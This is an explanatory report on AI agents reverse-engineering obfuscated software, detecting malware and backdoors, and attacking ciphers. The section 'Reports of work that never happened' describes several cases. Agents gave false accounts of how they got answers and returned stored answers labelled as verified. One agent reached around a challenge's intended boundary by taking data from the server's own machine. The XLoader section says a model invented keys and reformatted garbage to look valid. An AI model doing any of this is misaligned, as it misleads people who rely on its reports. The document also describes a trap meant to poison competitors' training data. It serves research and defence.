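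The failed runs are weaker evidence of the model's limits than the table suggests, because the supervisor stopped ten of the twelve, some after the agent had spent only two or three dollars. When Elastic applied virtualization twice, so that one invented processor ran inside another, the agent worked out the outer processor but spent most of its budget doing so. On code generated at run time, the agent recognised the mechanism but couldn't recover the constants it needed. Elastic thinks the model might have solved more with a larger budget and some guidance, which seems likely, but Elastic didn't test it.

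### Getting the secret without undoing the protection

In September 2026, Quarkslab, a security company that develops obfuscation, published an experiment it ran after a customer said that AI had made obfuscation obsolete. The company hid text in a series of increasingly protected programs and gave them to Claude Code. Most sessions used Opus 4.6, and the later ones used Opus 5. The agent had 80 minutes to recover the text and write a script that could extract it again.

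One program hid three short phrases. The other contained six strings encrypted with AES, a modern cipher, along with the master key needed to decrypt them. Both were built for a different type of processor from the one in the agent's sandbox, so the agent couldn't run them directly, but it had emulators, which imitate one processor on another.

The agent's approach was almost always the same:

1. Turn the program into readable machine instructions.
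2. Find the encrypted data and the routine that decodes it.
3. Copy that routine into a Python script, or run it in an emulator if it was too tangled to copy.
4. Read the decoded text.

The model didn't need to understand most of the code. One program had a routine with about 1,700 XOR instructions in 67 kilobytes of flattened code, and running the routine was far easier than working out what each instruction did. Quarkslab writes, "We never caught it defeating a protection," and this was true of every model Quarkslab tried.

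The obfuscation failed if the company wanted to hide the text, because the agent read it. It may have held if the company wanted to hide how something works, such as a pricing formula or a new compression method, because the agent got the output but no explanation. Schrittwieser and colleagues made the same distinction between extracting a secret and understanding a program.

Elastic's agents had no such shortcut, because they couldn't run the program and their score depended partly on describing the algorithm correctly. They still got full marks on two virtualized versions. On the version that Elastic had virtualized twice, the agent never reached the password, but it worked out the outer processor's handlers and wrote its own emulator for that processor, which amounts to undoing one layer of protection. Agents seem to use the easiest method available, so Quarkslab's result is weak evidence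 that they can't use a harder one.

One of Quarkslab's examples also complicates its claim. An agent found that the program calculated each character of a hidden phrase by combining five tables of constants and a variable with Boolean arithmetic. It checked the variable, found that it made no difference, and read off the phrase. The agent had worked out what that expression did, though it left the rest of the program obfuscated.

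### Reports of work that never happened

Sometimes the easiest way to get the answers was to look outside the program. One of Quarkslab's workspaces still contained the list of phrases that the company had used to build the challenge. The agent found the list, returned the right answers, and wrote a fluent but false account of decrypting them in an emulator.

In a separate experiment, an agent had to get an Android app's server to accept a forged request. After failing repeatedly, it noticed that the server was running on the same computer and took what it needed from there. When a researcher asked whether it had cheated, the agent called that a fair point.

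Other scripts gave the right answer but misdescribed how the agent had found it. For example, the script for the phrase hidden with Boolean arithmetic opened with a comment describing an emulator, but it never loaded one and only printed the phrase. The agent had done real analysis in that case but left it out of the script. In another session, the agent wrote a fallback that returned the answer as a "verified result" if the emulation failed. Sometimes such an answer came from an earlier session on a similar challenge that happened to hide the same phrase.

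Agents also settled on wrong explanations early and rarely reconsidered them. Some of Quarkslab's programs included checks for debuggers and emulators, and the agents repeatedly described these programs as spyware or malware that was contacting its operator, sometimes inventing evidence to support this. One agent saw "sh2" in a filename and looked for code for the SH-2, a Hitachi processor from the 1990s. Quarkslab had used it to mean "string hider, version 2".

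The reports sounded equally confident whether they were right or wrong. Quarkslab calls the work exploratory and doesn't count how often any of this happened, so the examples can't be used to estimate a rate. They do show that a correct answer, or a script that prints it, doesn't prove that an agent has broken the obfuscation, because the agent may not have got the answer from the program. Running the script on a second program with different hidden text would expose most of the fakes.

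### Newer models and stronger protection

The best evidence on models newer than Opus 5 comes from SRE-Bench, the set of private programs by Spence and colleagues. Besides the ordinary builds, they made 128 protected ones using eight combinations of 44 protection mechanisms. The protected builds stay encrypted on disk, and some decrypt only the part about to run. The keys depend partly on checks for debuggers and other tools, so a program may decrypt into nonsense if someone is watching it run.

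The team scored the agents out of 6 on protected and unprotected programs compiled with the same settings. With protection, GPT-6 Astra's score fell by only 0.10 points, while GPT-5.6 Sol's fell from 4.69 to 2.50 and Claude Fable 5.1's fell from 5.33 to 0.32. The next table shows how much the models spent per point. In that table, the unprotected programs include every kind of build.

| Model | Average score on protected programs | Cost per point, unprotected | Cost per point, protected |
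|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 5.73 | $2.15 | $3.18 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.50 | $6.52 | $22.39 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.33 | $7.22 | $66.98 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.32 | $6.93 | $105.79 |

These were the public versions of the models, with a limit of 500 steps and six hours for each program. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models were also tested without safeguards or a spending cap, and the results changed a lot. Claude Opus 5.5 fully solved 85% of its attempts at unprotected programs and between 70% and 88% of its attempts at protected ones, depending on the combination of protections. Claude Mythos 5.1 solved 54% of its attempts at unprotected programs and between 50% and 53% at protected ones. With four attempts at each program, Opus 5.5 solved at least 14 of the 16 programs in every protected group.

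How long a model thinks also matters. Across all the programs, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 6% of its attempts at a medium setting and 56% at the highest, where it produced about eight times as much output. A low score on protected code can therefore mean that the model ran out of budget, much as happened in Elastic's test.

Four of the eight combinations keep the decryption key out of the file and fetch it from a licence server each time the program runs. GPT-6 Astra still averaged at least 5.56 on each of them. Spence and colleagues explain that the key has to be in the computer's memory while the program runs with permission, so someone who controls the computer can read it there.

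Vals AI's *SRE Bench* (2026), a results page from a company that helped develop the benchmark, reported on 1 September that protecting programs roughly halved agents' success rates. The most expensive runs were mostly on protected programs that the agent never cracked. GPT-6 Astra's results had not yet been published.

SRE-Bench mainly tests protections that conceal the code until it runs. An agent that captures the decrypted code can read it much like any other compiled program. Tigress rewrites the code itself, so capturing it in memory doesn't make it readable. The newest models would probably do much better than Opus 4.6 on Elastic's heavy combinations, but SRE-Bench doesn't show how much better.

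### Is obfuscation finished?

Quarkslab tells its customer that obfuscation "still multiplies attacker cost". Elastic reaches a similar conclusion, and the numbers support both. How much that increase matters depends on how many programs someone has to read.

Spence and colleagues cite an estimate that about 732,000 new malware samples appear every day. Analysing all of them would cost about $315,000 a day at $0.43 each, the cost of analysing Elastic's unobfuscated program, and $4.4 million a day at $6 each. No antivirus company would send every sample to an agent, but obfuscation that adds a few dollars to the cost of each analysis still helps attackers who release many samples.

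A software company with one valuable program is in a much worse position. An attacker who wants its secret can easily afford $6, or even $600, and once one attacker succeeds, everyone else can get a copy. The customer who said obfuscation was finished was close to right about secrets like this.

The extra cost also shrinks as models improve. GPT-6 Astra spent $3.18 per point on protected programs, less than half of what GPT-5.6 Sol spent per point on unprotected ones. Obfuscators will improve too. Elastic and *Acoda* (2026), for example, have already developed obfuscation aimed specifically at language models, which raised the cost of analysis in Elastic's tests.

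Stronger protection doesn't cancel out better models, however, because a company can add it only to new releases, not to the copies that customers already have. Anyone who keeps an old copy can try again whenever a better model comes out.

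## Secrets and malicious code inside shipped software

An attacker who reads a program may find a password or access key, an algorithm, an unannounced feature, or the code that checks whether a customer has paid. Updates can also reveal security flaws. Reading programs with less effort does more damage in some of these cases than in others. It also helps defenders, who spend much of their time searching other people's programs for malicious code.

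### What developers leave in their programs

A program that uses an online service often contains a password or access key for it. A plain search can find a key stored as text. Models help more with keys that developers have split up or scrambled, like the strings that Quarkslab's agents recovered. *We hid backdoors in ~40 MB binaries* (Grabowski, Strzaliński and colleagues, 2026) points out that network routers often have hidden administrator passwords in their firmware (the software built into a device) so that the vendor can fix problems remotely. Anyone who discovers such a password gets the same access as the vendor.

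Algorithms are harder to steal than keys, but they are also harder to replace. A company may have spent years developing the compression method its customers pay for. The results of Doria and colleagues matter most for algorithms, because their best models explained small compiled programs about as well as the best human analysts did.

Companies often ship the code for a new feature months before they switch it on. A few enthusiasts have long searched popular apps for the names of the switches that control these features. Now anyone can have AI agents compare each version of an app with the last, as Alderson did. The features wouldn't have stayed secret for long anyway, and a company that cares about secrecy can leave the code out until launch day.

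A licence check runs on the customer's own computer, so it can only delay a customer who wants to use the program without a licence. That delay can be worth a lot, for example to the publisher of a game that makes much of its money in the first few weeks. If AI agents help unlocked copies appear sooner, the protection may no longer be worth its cost.

Comparing a program before and after a security patch shows where the flaw was, and anyone who hasn't installed the update is still vulnerable. Carlini and colleagues gave Claude Mythos Preview a list of 100 known memory flaws in Linux, and the model picked 40 that looked exploitable. More than half of its attempts to turn these into working attacks succeeded, each giving an ordinary user full control of the machine.

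Linux is open source, so anyone can read its fixes. For closed software, an attacker has to compare compiled versions to find a fix. This comparison used to take a specialist, but the SRE-Bench results suggest that it won't delay the strongest models for long. Microsoft's *Autonomous AI Cyberattacks*, a blog post from November 2026, already lists comparing patches as something attackers can use agents to do.

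### What a perfect obfuscator could do

The experiments with Tigress and Quarkslab's tools don't rule out a much better obfuscator that could hide everything. In *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs* (2001), Barak, Goldreich and colleagues defined an ideal in which having the obfuscated program is no more useful than sending inputs to a copy on someone else's server and seeing the outputs. They proved that no method can achieve this for every program.

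The idea of the proof fits into a few lines of JavaScript.

```javascript
function f(x) {
  if (x === a) return b;
  if (typeof x === "function" && x(a) === b) return secret;
  return 0;
}
```

Here `a` and `b` are long random numbers stored in the program. If the input is `a`, the function `f` returns `b`. If the input is another program, `f` runs it on `a` and reveals the secret if the result is `b`.

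Someone who can only send inputs to a server will practically always get 0. They would have to guess `a`, or guess `b` and send a program that returns it. (The proof assumes that a program sent this way can't send information back to its sender.) Someone who has a copy of `f` can run `f(f)`. The inner copy receives `a` and returns `b`, so the outer copy returns the secret. Obfuscating the code doesn't prevent this, because the obfuscated version has to behave the same way as the original.

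The full proof is longer, partly because it also covers programs that can't accept an input as large as themselves. Barak and colleagues used similar tricks to design encryption schemes that are secure in normal use but allow anyone who has a program that encrypts with the key to recover the key, however well the program is obfuscated.

These programs are contrived, and the theorem doesn't rule out protecting particular useful programs, such as password checks. A program can store a hash of the password instead of the password itself. A hash is the output of a function that is easy to compute but impractical to reverse. The program hashes whatever the user enters and compares the result with the stored hash. If the password is long and random, reading the code doesn't reveal it. Elastic's agents could recover the password because the program they were given stored it in a reversible form.

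Barak and colleagues also proposed a weaker goal, indistinguishability obfuscation. It concerns any two programs $C_0$ and $C_1$ that have the same size and give the same output for every input. An obfuscator $\mathcal{O}$ meets the goal if nobody can tell $\mathcal{O}(C_0)$ from $\mathcal{O}(C_1)$ in a realistic amount of time. For example, nobody could tell from the obfuscated code whether the shipping function's threshold was originally `50` or `25+25`, if both versions were first padded to the same size.

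This guarantee indirectly protects a program's secret if another program of the same size does the same job without containing it. The obfuscated version can't reveal the secret, because that would show which of the two programs it came from. If every program that does the job gives the secret away, as with `f`, the obfuscation doesn't help.

For more than a decade, nobody knew how to build such an obfuscator. The first serious candidate, in 2013, relied on new mathematical tools that other researchers soon attacked. *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions* (Jain, Lin and Sahai, 2021) gave the first construction based on assumptions that cryptographers had studied for years.

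Earlier work had shown that it would be enough to build a special kind of encryption, in which a key reveals the result of one calculation on the encrypted data and nothing else. Well-understood tools could do this only for quadratic formulas, which are too simple to generate the random-looking numbers the scheme needs. Jain, Lin and Sahai got around this limit by publishing a masked version of the starting numbers, with occasional errors added. Anyone can do the complicated part of the calculation on this public version, and a quadratic formula then corrects the few results that the errors made wrong.

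Indistinguishability obfuscation isn't in commercial use because it is far too slow. In *5Gen-C* (2017), Carmer, Malozemoff and Raykova built working obfuscators of an earlier type and used them on a small keyed function with a 12-bit input, which allows 4,096 possible inputs. Obfuscating it took almost four hours, and running the result once took about an hour. The 2021 construction has stronger foundations, but it was meant to prove that such obfuscation is possible, not to make it fast. One of its assumptions would also fail against a large quantum computer.

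For software that companies can sell today, then, a program that contains everything needed to produce a secret protects it by effort only.

### The Claude Code leak

On 31 March 2026, a developer called Chaofan Shou noticed that Anthropic had included a source map in the npm package for Claude Code. Source maps help developers debug minified code by linking each position in the minified file to a position in the original, and they can include the original's full text. This one exposed about 512,000 lines of readable code. Anthropic withdrew the package, but many people had already copied it.

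The minified version of the program had long been public, since every user had to download it. The leak is therefore an unusually good measure of what minification had hidden.

Some of the details that got the most attention were probably never hidden. The code included a list of swear words and phrases like "this sucks", which the program looked for in users' messages to tell when they were frustrated. Minification leaves such a list readable. The instructions for coordinating several agents were also mostly plain English addressed to the model.

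The comments were new. One from March recorded that 1,279 sessions had each failed at least 50 times in a row while trying to shorten a long conversation, wasting about 250,000 requests a day. Anthropic fixed this by making the program stop retrying after three failures. Someone reading the minified code could have found the limit of three, but not the reason for it or the number of wasted requests.

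The source map also contained code that Anthropic removes from the public version. One mode, for use outside Anthropic's own projects, included instructions for the agent not to mention internal codenames or the name Claude Code. The public build replaces this mode's functions with stubs that do nothing, so even a perfect reader couldn't have recovered the original functions from the minified file.

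Other parts revealed Anthropic's plans, with many references to KAIROS, an unreleased mode in which the agent would keep working in the background and tidy up its memory at night. It's less clear how much of this someone could have pieced together from the minified file. The code also described a trap that works better when nobody knows about it, which adds fake tools to the model's instructions so that a competitor who recorded Claude Code's traffic to train another model would collect bad data.

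For anyone with a capable agent, the leak mostly saved time in reading code that customers were already running. The new information was Anthropic's reasons and plans, and code the company had never meant to ship. The leak didn't expose the Claude model itself, which runs on Anthropic's servers and was in neither file.

### Friction and hard barriers

A week after the leak, Carlini and colleagues warned that models may weaken defences that use friction to make security flaws harder to exploit. The warning may also apply to minification and obfuscation, which add friction by making code harder to read.

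Their results show how quickly friction can become less effective as a defense. Claude Opus 4.6 tried several hundred times to turn a set of flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks, and succeeded twice. When the team repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, that model succeeded 181 times.

Hard barriers did better, and the team still considers them important. One is a rule that an area of memory can be writable or executable but not both, so an attacker can't simply write new instructions there and run them. Mythos Preview scanned the Linux kernel several thousand times and found flaws that an attacker could trigger over a network, but the kernel's layers of defences stopped it from exploiting any of them remotely. When it already had an ordinary user's account on the machine, it took full control in nearly a dozen cases by combining two, three or four flaws.

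Security engineers gave three pieces of advice about shipped software before language models existed, and all three are more urgent now that models can read code for little money. The most effective is to keep secrets on a server. The customer's program sends a request, the server uses the key or runs the algorithm, and only the result comes back. The server is then a black box, which Barak and colleagues showed obfuscation can't provide in general. But the company has to pay for the server, and the program stops working when the connection fails.

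Moving code to a server doesn't hide everything about it, because customers can still learn from the server's answers. If a shop moved its shipping function to a server, anyone could find the 50-euro threshold by asking for a few quotes. A server is much better at hiding a long random key, or an algorithm too complicated to work out from examples.

When a program has to carry a key, developers can give each customer a separate one with limited rights and replace it often, so that a key from an old copy no longer works. They cannot protect an algorithm this way, because a competitor who has understood it will still know it after the software changes.

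The third piece of advice is to patch faster. Attackers can use a patch to find the flaw it fixes, then attack customers who haven't installed it yet. Carlini and colleagues say that Mythos Preview wrote some attacks in hours that expert testers thought would have taken them weeks. An update that installs itself overnight may still arrive in time, but a router that nobody has updated since they bought it will remain vulnerable.

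### Trade secrets, contracts and clones

Trade-secret law does little to stop people from reading software they have obtained lawfully. The US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 does not treat reverse engineering as an improper way to learn a secret. The EU's Trade Secrets Directive, from the same year, lets people study, take apart and test a product they lawfully have, unless they are under a valid duty not to.

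Many software companies try to impose such a duty through their licences. US courts have enforced some of these licences, as in *Bowers v. Baystate* (2003), where a company had agreed to one that banned reverse engineering. A separate US law restricts breaking the technical locks on copyrighted works, with some exceptions. EU law restricts such licences more. Under the 2009 Software Directive, a licence can't forbid a lawful user from observing how a program behaves, or from decompiling it when that is necessary to make another program work with it.

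AI agents that can read code cheaply could weaken trade secrets in another way. US law protects information only if other people can't readily find it out by proper means, and the EU has a similar condition. If an agent can explain a shipped program's algorithm for a few dollars, a competitor might argue that the algorithm was never a trade secret. This argument seems strong for code that is only minified, and weaker for a program that an expert and several agents would need a week to understand.

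US law distinguishes accidental leaks from reverse engineering, and someone who uses a leaked trade secret may be liable if they knew it had got out by mistake. Once thousands of people have copies, the owner will find it hard to argue that it is still a secret, but they still have the copyright.

Copyright protects the code that a programmer wrote but not what the program does. The EU's highest court confirmed this in *SAS Institute v. World Programming* (2012), a case about software that reproduced the functions of a rival's product. Companies that want to copy a product's functions safely sometimes use a "clean room", in which one team studies the original and describes what it does, and a second team that has never seen the original code writes a new program from the description.

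This separation is hard to prove when an AI model writes the clone. The same model may read the old program and write the new one, and it may have seen the original source code in training. Even a clone that looks nothing like the original may have started as a close translation of it. The person who orders the clone may not hold the copyright to much of it, because US copyright requires a human author. Courts have not settled how to treat these clones.

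### Detecting malware and backdoors

Defenders usually want to know whether a program is malicious before they want a full explanation of it. They care about how much malware a system catches, but also how often it flags harmless programs, because someone has to deal with every false alarm.

Microsoft's *Project Ire autonomously identifies malware at scale* (August 2025) describes an agent that takes programs apart with decompilers and other tools, then classifies them as malicious or harmless. Choi (2026), in *MARS*, asked six models to classify programs from summaries, which included the text each program contained and the outside functions it used. Grabowski and colleagues added backdoors (hidden ways in) to open-source network software and asked agents to find them in the compiled programs. Quesma's *Can AI find backdoors in raw machine code?* reports newer results from this test.

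| Test | System | Malicious programs caught | Harmless programs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public collection of Windows drivers | Project Ire | 83% | 2% |
| Nearly 4,000 files that other tools couldn't classify | Project Ire | 26% | 4% |
| 597 Windows programs | Choi's six models, average | 90.8% | 5.7% |
| 598 Linux programs | Choi's six models, average | 82.6% | 0.7% |
| Network software with added backdoors | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 49% | 17% |
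| Network software with added backdoors | GPT-5.2 Codex, highest setting | 46% | 0% |

The second row is probably closest to real work at an antivirus company. The files were newer than the models' training data, and Microsoft had set them aside for human experts because its automatic tools had failed on them. Of the files that Project Ire flagged as malicious, 89% actually were.

That 89% depends heavily on the mix of files. Microsoft's figures imply that slightly more than half of the files were malicious. If only one in a thousand were, the same error rates would produce about 150 false alarms for every piece of malware caught. Project Ire is therefore more useful for files that already look suspicious than for scanning everything on a computer. Microsoft also reports that Project Ire built a strong enough case against one sample from an advanced hacking group to justify blocking the malware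 automatically. Microsoft's undated page *Project Ire* repeats the driver results but gives no newer ones.

Choi's results look much better, but his programs were easier to classify. About 88% of the 32-bit Windows programs in his collection were malicious, compared with 14% of the 64-bit ones. He trained a simple classifier using only the processor type, the file's size, how random its bytes looked, and whether it was packed or signed. Its accuracy, averaged over malicious and harmless programs, was 93.6% on Windows and 88.8% on Linux, compared with 92.4% and 90.9% for the AI models.

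The models probably used more than these clues, though. On the 300 programs the simple classifier was least sure about, the models were right 84% to 94% of the time, compared with 71% for the classifier. Unlike the classifier, the models also hadn't trained on the collection.

Choi also tried to make the verdicts easier to check. He had each model list a program's suspicious features and rate how serious they were, instead of giving a verdict, and a fixed formula added up the ratings. An analyst could then see why a program had been flagged, but all six models became less accurate, by 3.7 to 20.9 percentage points.

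Antivirus companies also have to keep costs down. In *Multi-View Decompilation for LLM-Based Malware Classification*, Efe and Raina (2026) tested five low-cost models on 100 decompiled programs, half of them malicious. The models missed malware more often than they flagged harmless programs. Four of the five did better when they saw the output of two different decompilers, because one sometimes showed clearly what the other had obscured. The best model, Claude Haiku 4.5, had an F1 score of 92.5 out of 100. In *A Decompilation-Driven Framework for Malware Detection with Large Language Models*, Chawla and Prasad (2026) found that training a model for the task helped a lot, but that the trained model did notably worse on newer malware. They concluded that standard models couldn't yet replace antivirus software.

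Backdoors are harder to detect because they may take up only a dozen lines in an otherwise legitimate program with thousands of functions. The ones that Grabowski and colleagues added were simple enough for a skilled person to find fairly easily. Claude Opus 4.5 found one of them in five minutes, after it noticed that a web server's library used a function for running system commands.

In another program, Claude Opus 4.6 found the right function and saw that it ran system commands, but decided this was a normal feature. It never checked where the commands came from, and anyone on the network could send them in messages. Gemini 3 Pro made the opposite mistake and reported a backdoor in code that only read a number from the program's settings. As with logic errors, an agent has to know what the program is supposed to do.

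Across all the models in the original test, 28% of the checks on clean programs ended in a false alarm. Grabowski and colleagues say practical malware detection would need a rate below 0.001%. GPT-5.2 Codex had a rate of 0%, which is encouraging, but the benchmark has only 33 tasks, too few to show whether a model comes near that target. The newest models would probably find more of the backdoors, given how well they read compiled code in SRE-Bench, but SRE-Bench doesn't measure false-alarm rates, which matter just as much.

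### Taking malware apart

Once analysts know that a program is malicious, they want to know what it does and which servers it contacts, so they can block those servers. The first step is to deobfuscate the code, and models working without tools did this badly. Chen and colleagues included 4,515 obfuscated malicious scripts in their JavaScript benchmark. On average, 15% of the models' deobfuscated scripts behaved like the originals, compared with 63% for ordinary programs. The two conventional tools achieved 84% and 86%. GPT-4o did especially badly because it refused many of the requests.

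*Can LLMs Deobfuscate Binary Code?* reports a similar problem with compiled malware. In this benchmark, DeepSeek-R1 made the code about 60% less complex but had trouble preserving the meaning of heavily obfuscated arithmetic, so it is dangerous to rely on the simplified code when looking for an exact key or address.

*Beating XLoader at Speed* (Bukhteyev, 2025) shows how much difference tools and an expert can make. XLoader is an information-stealing malware family that the security company Check Point considers one of the hardest to analyse. It decrypts parts of its code just before using them and encrypts them again afterwards. It also hides the addresses of its real control servers among dozens of fakes.

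Bukhteyev exported all the data a professional decompiler could produce on a new sample and gave it to GPT-5, which could write and run scripts. He first asked for an initial analysis, keeping the request deliberately vague. In less than nine minutes, the model identified one of the ciphers, worked out that the real program was packed inside, and suggested, without being told, that the sample looked like XLoader. Check Point says the approach reduced days of work to hours. The analysis uncovered 64 hidden server addresses, according to TechRadar's *One of the most devious malware strains might have been cracked*.

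When the model couldn't find a key that XLoader calculates only while running, it also sometimes invented one. Once, after a mistake with a key had produced garbage, it reformatted the garbage so that it looked more like a proper result. Bukhteyev then required the model to quote the exact line of code behind every number and to report what it couldn't find. He still had to run the malware under a debugger to read some keys from memory.

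This work involved only one malware family and an expert who knew what a right answer should look like, so it is weak evidence of how an agent would do alone. But the time saved matters a lot, because XLoader's developers rely on releasing new versions faster than analysts can finish analyzing the old ones.

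## Ciphertext and encrypted-looking text

A string of random-looking characters in a program's settings could be ordinary text in another format, which anyone can convert back, or ciphertext that nobody can read without the key. Language models can now handle most of the easy cases. Like people, they can't read a message encrypted with a sound modern cipher unless they have the key. But in 2026 they began to find weaknesses in the mathematics behind some ciphers, which may eventually matter far more.

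### Four kinds of unreadable text

Here is the message "Meet at noon" disguised in five ways.

| Method | Result | What a reader needs |
|---|---|---|
| Base64, an encoding | `TWVldCBhdCBub29u` | to recognise the format |
| ROT13, an encoding | `Zrrg ng abba` | to recognise the format |
| Vigenère, a classical cipher, with the keyword KEY | `WICD ER XSMX` | the keyword, or enough text to work it out |
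| A private code | "Auntie has a cold" | to know what the correspondents agreed |
| AES-128, a modern cipher | 16 bytes that look random | the 128-bit key |

Encodings have no key, so anyone who recognises Base64 can decode a password stored in it. Base64 writes any data in 64 common characters so that it can pass through systems built for text, such as email. ROT13, another encoding, moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet, and people use it to hide spoilers.

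People worked classical ciphers by hand, using a key that was usually weak. The Vigenère cipher in the table has the key KEY, so it moves letters forward by 10, 4 and 24 places in turn, the distances of K, E and Y from A. In a private code, an innocent phrase stands for something else, as in the telegram about the dead father. The rules may be known only to the people who made them up.

AES is the most widely used modern cipher that encrypts and decrypts with the same key. Programs often print its output in Base64 because raw bytes would garble a text file. Decoding a Base64 string may therefore produce a readable sentence or only random-looking bytes, as with the encrypted reasoning that some AI providers return with an answer.

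### When the text alone is enough

Shannon worked out how much ciphertext it takes to pin down a message. Suppose an eavesdropper has $N$ letters of ciphertext and tries every key. Each letter could be any of 26, which amounts to 4.7 bits of information, but English is so predictable that it carries only about 1.5 bits per letter. The difference, $D \approx 3.2$ bits, is the redundancy. A wrong key produces more or less random letters, and the chance that $N$ random letters happen to form sensible English is about $2^{-DN}$. If it takes $H(K)$ bits to specify the key, there are $2^{H(K)}$ keys to try, so the number of wrong keys that give sensible English is about

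$$2^{H(K)} \times 2^{-DN} = 2^{H(K)-DN}$$

This falls to one when $N$ reaches

$$U = \frac{H(K)}{D}$$

which Shannon called the unicity distance. For the newspaper-puzzle cipher, $H(K) = \log_2(26!)$, or about 88 bits, and $88/3.2$ is about 28 letters. With much less text than that, several messages fit equally well and no amount of skill can tell which one is right. The 50 letters that Shannon allowed leave a comfortable margin.

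A Caesar cipher, which moves every letter by the same number of places, has only 26 keys. Its unicity distance is $4.7/3.2$, or about 1.5 letters. This is an average, and short words can still be ambiguous. For example, a ciphertext that decrypts to SLEEP with one shift decrypts to BUNNY with another.

AES-128 has $2^{128}$ keys, about $3.4 \times 10^{38}$, yet its unicity distance is also short. A wrong key produces random bytes of 8 bits each, so the redundancy of English is about 6.5 bits per character and the unicity distance is $128/6.5$, or about 20 characters. An encrypted email of two lines therefore has only one sensible reading. The unicity distance doesn't measure the work needed to find that reading. A computer that tried a trillion keys a second would need about ten billion billion years to try them all.

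Even a stronger model can't tell from the text alone what a privately agreed phrase such as "Auntie has a cold" means, because it could mean anything. If the correspondents reuse the phrase and always meet at noon afterwards, someone watching them may notice the pattern and work out the meaning.

### The benchmarks of 2025

In *CipherBank*, Li, Pei and colleagues (2025) encrypted 262 short texts with nine simple ciphers. They showed each model three texts with their encrypted versions, then asked it to decrypt a new one. An answer counted only if every character was right. Here are some of the results.

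| Cipher | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | o1 | DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-4o (August 2024) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROT13 | 83% | 60% | 73% | 38% |
| Text written backwards | 64% | 15% | 11% | 25% |
| Neighbouring letters swapped | 7% | 32% | under 1% | 2% |
| Vigenère | 2% | 7% | under 1% | under 1% |
| Average of all nine | 45% | 41% | 26% | 9% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 were the best models tested. They struggled more with careful copying than with cryptography. Reading a text backwards takes no codebreaking, but a model has to keep track of every letter, and models process text in chunks that usually contain several letters. Li and colleagues also added noise to some texts, partly to make it harder for a model to guess the rest of a sentence from its context.

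That shortcut matters because a model that recognises a few words can fill in the others with likely phrases instead of applying the rule. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Cryptanalysis and Side-Channel Vulnerabilities* (Maskey, Zhu and Naseem, 2025) measured near misses as well as exact answers. On the Caesar cipher, GPT-4o mini got 41% of texts exactly right, but its answers were on average 86% similar to the originals. The model may have filled gaps with familiar words, although simple slips could have the same effect.

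Maskey and colleagues concluded that models decrypt only the methods that are common in their training data. Claude 3.5 Sonnet exactly decrypted 98% of texts in the Caesar cipher, 96% in Morse code, and 92% in a cipher that reverses the alphabet. It decrypted 1% in Vigenère and none in the other five methods, including AES and RSA. The Caesar texts all used a shift of three, the one in most textbooks, so the test doesn't show whether the model could handle another shift, such as eleven.

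The models scored zero on both AES and RSA, but for different reasons. The AES texts used random 128-bit keys, so no model or person could have decrypted them. RSA depends on the difficulty of splitting a large number into its two prime factors, but the number in this test was only 3,233. Anyone with a pocket calculator can find that it is 61 × 53, which is enough to work out the private key. The models had to do all the arithmetic without tools, and their failure is not evidence about the security of RSA.

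### Disguised languages and models that can run code

A newer model did no better on a puzzle-style substitution in March 2026, though it wasn't asked to break a code. In *RASHID*, Bafna, Shim and colleagues (2026) studied how well models learn an unfamiliar language from material in the prompt. To create languages that no model could have seen, they took ten real ones, including French, Turkish and Hindi, and consistently replaced each letter with another, swapping vowels for vowels and consonants for consonants. They gave each language an invented name and had GPT-5.1 translate passages from it into English.

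Given only the disguised passage, GPT-5.1 scored below 5 on BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation on a scale from 0 to 100. A model can get a score that high by copying names and punctuation. Dictionaries, example translations and grammar notes helped, but Bafna and colleagues still judged the translations unusable. In a separate check, models couldn't undo the cipher even with step-by-step instructions.

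The passages were whole paragraphs, far longer than the unicity distance, so they contained enough information to recover the original. The models lacked a reliable way to test thousands of possible keys. A short program can do this by starting with a random key, swapping two letters, keeping the change if the result looks more like real language, and repeating. Maskey and colleagues mention the Copiale cipher, an 18th-century German manuscript that Kevin Knight and two colleagues read in 2011 with the help of statistical software and no language model.

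An agent can write such a program itself. Quarkslab's agents did harder things when they turned decoding routines into Python scripts, and a late-2026 agent could probably solve a few hundred letters of a classical cipher by doing little more than trying the common cipher types. The 2025 scores are therefore a poor guide to what is safe now. Very short texts are still safe in the sense that they don't contain enough information to determine the right solution, but an agent may still return a fluent wrong answer.

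### Attacks that models have found

Finding a flaw in a cipher is usually much harder than reading one encrypted message, but much more valuable, because the flaw can expose everything that anyone has encrypted with that cipher. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes two attacks that Claude Mythos Preview found mostly by itself, at a cost of about $100,000 each.

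One attack was on HAWK, a proposed method for digital signatures, which prove that a message came from the holder of a secret key. The US standards institute NIST was considering HAWK for use once quantum computers exist, and it had survived two years of expert review. In about 60 hours, Mythos Preview found an unexploited symmetry in HAWK's mathematics that cut the work needed to recover a key for the smallest version from $2^{64}$ steps to $2^{38}$, a factor of 67 million. The larger versions remained impractical to break. Anthropic estimates that the work fell from $2^{150}$ to $2^{108}$ steps for HAWK-512 and from $2^{288}$ to $2^{182}$ for HAWK-1024 (The Hacker News, 2026). According to *AI and Crypto, Friends and Foes* (Birch, 2026), HAWK's designers confirmed the finding and withdrew their proposal.

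The other attack was on a weakened version of AES. AES-128 scrambles its input in ten rounds, and researchers study versions with fewer rounds to see how much security margin the full cipher has. Mythos Preview sped up the best attack of its type on the seven-round version by a factor of 200 to 800. The attacker must still get $2^{105}$ chosen messages encrypted with the same key, so the attack is impractical even against the weakened version.

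Claude initially refused to take the AES problem seriously and reported that there was nothing easy to find. A researcher told it that models tend to assume the task is impossible and don't try. Claude then rewrote its agents' instructions to tell them to look for new ideas, and it found the main idea three days after the researcher told it to work on seven-round AES. Earlier negative results from models may partly reflect the same assumption that the task is impossible.

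Checking the AES attack took longer than finding it. Two researchers, neither of them a cryptographer, needed nearly a month to convince themselves that it was correct. The HAWK attack was easier to check because it can be run on the smallest version of HAWK. Another attack that Mythos Preview found, on 13 of the 24 rounds of a cipher called LEA, can also be run. To check either attack, someone picks a random key, runs the attack and sees whether it recovers that key. This check is as good as the byte comparison in game decompilation, and it probably makes ciphers that are weak enough to break in practice unusually suitable targets for agents.

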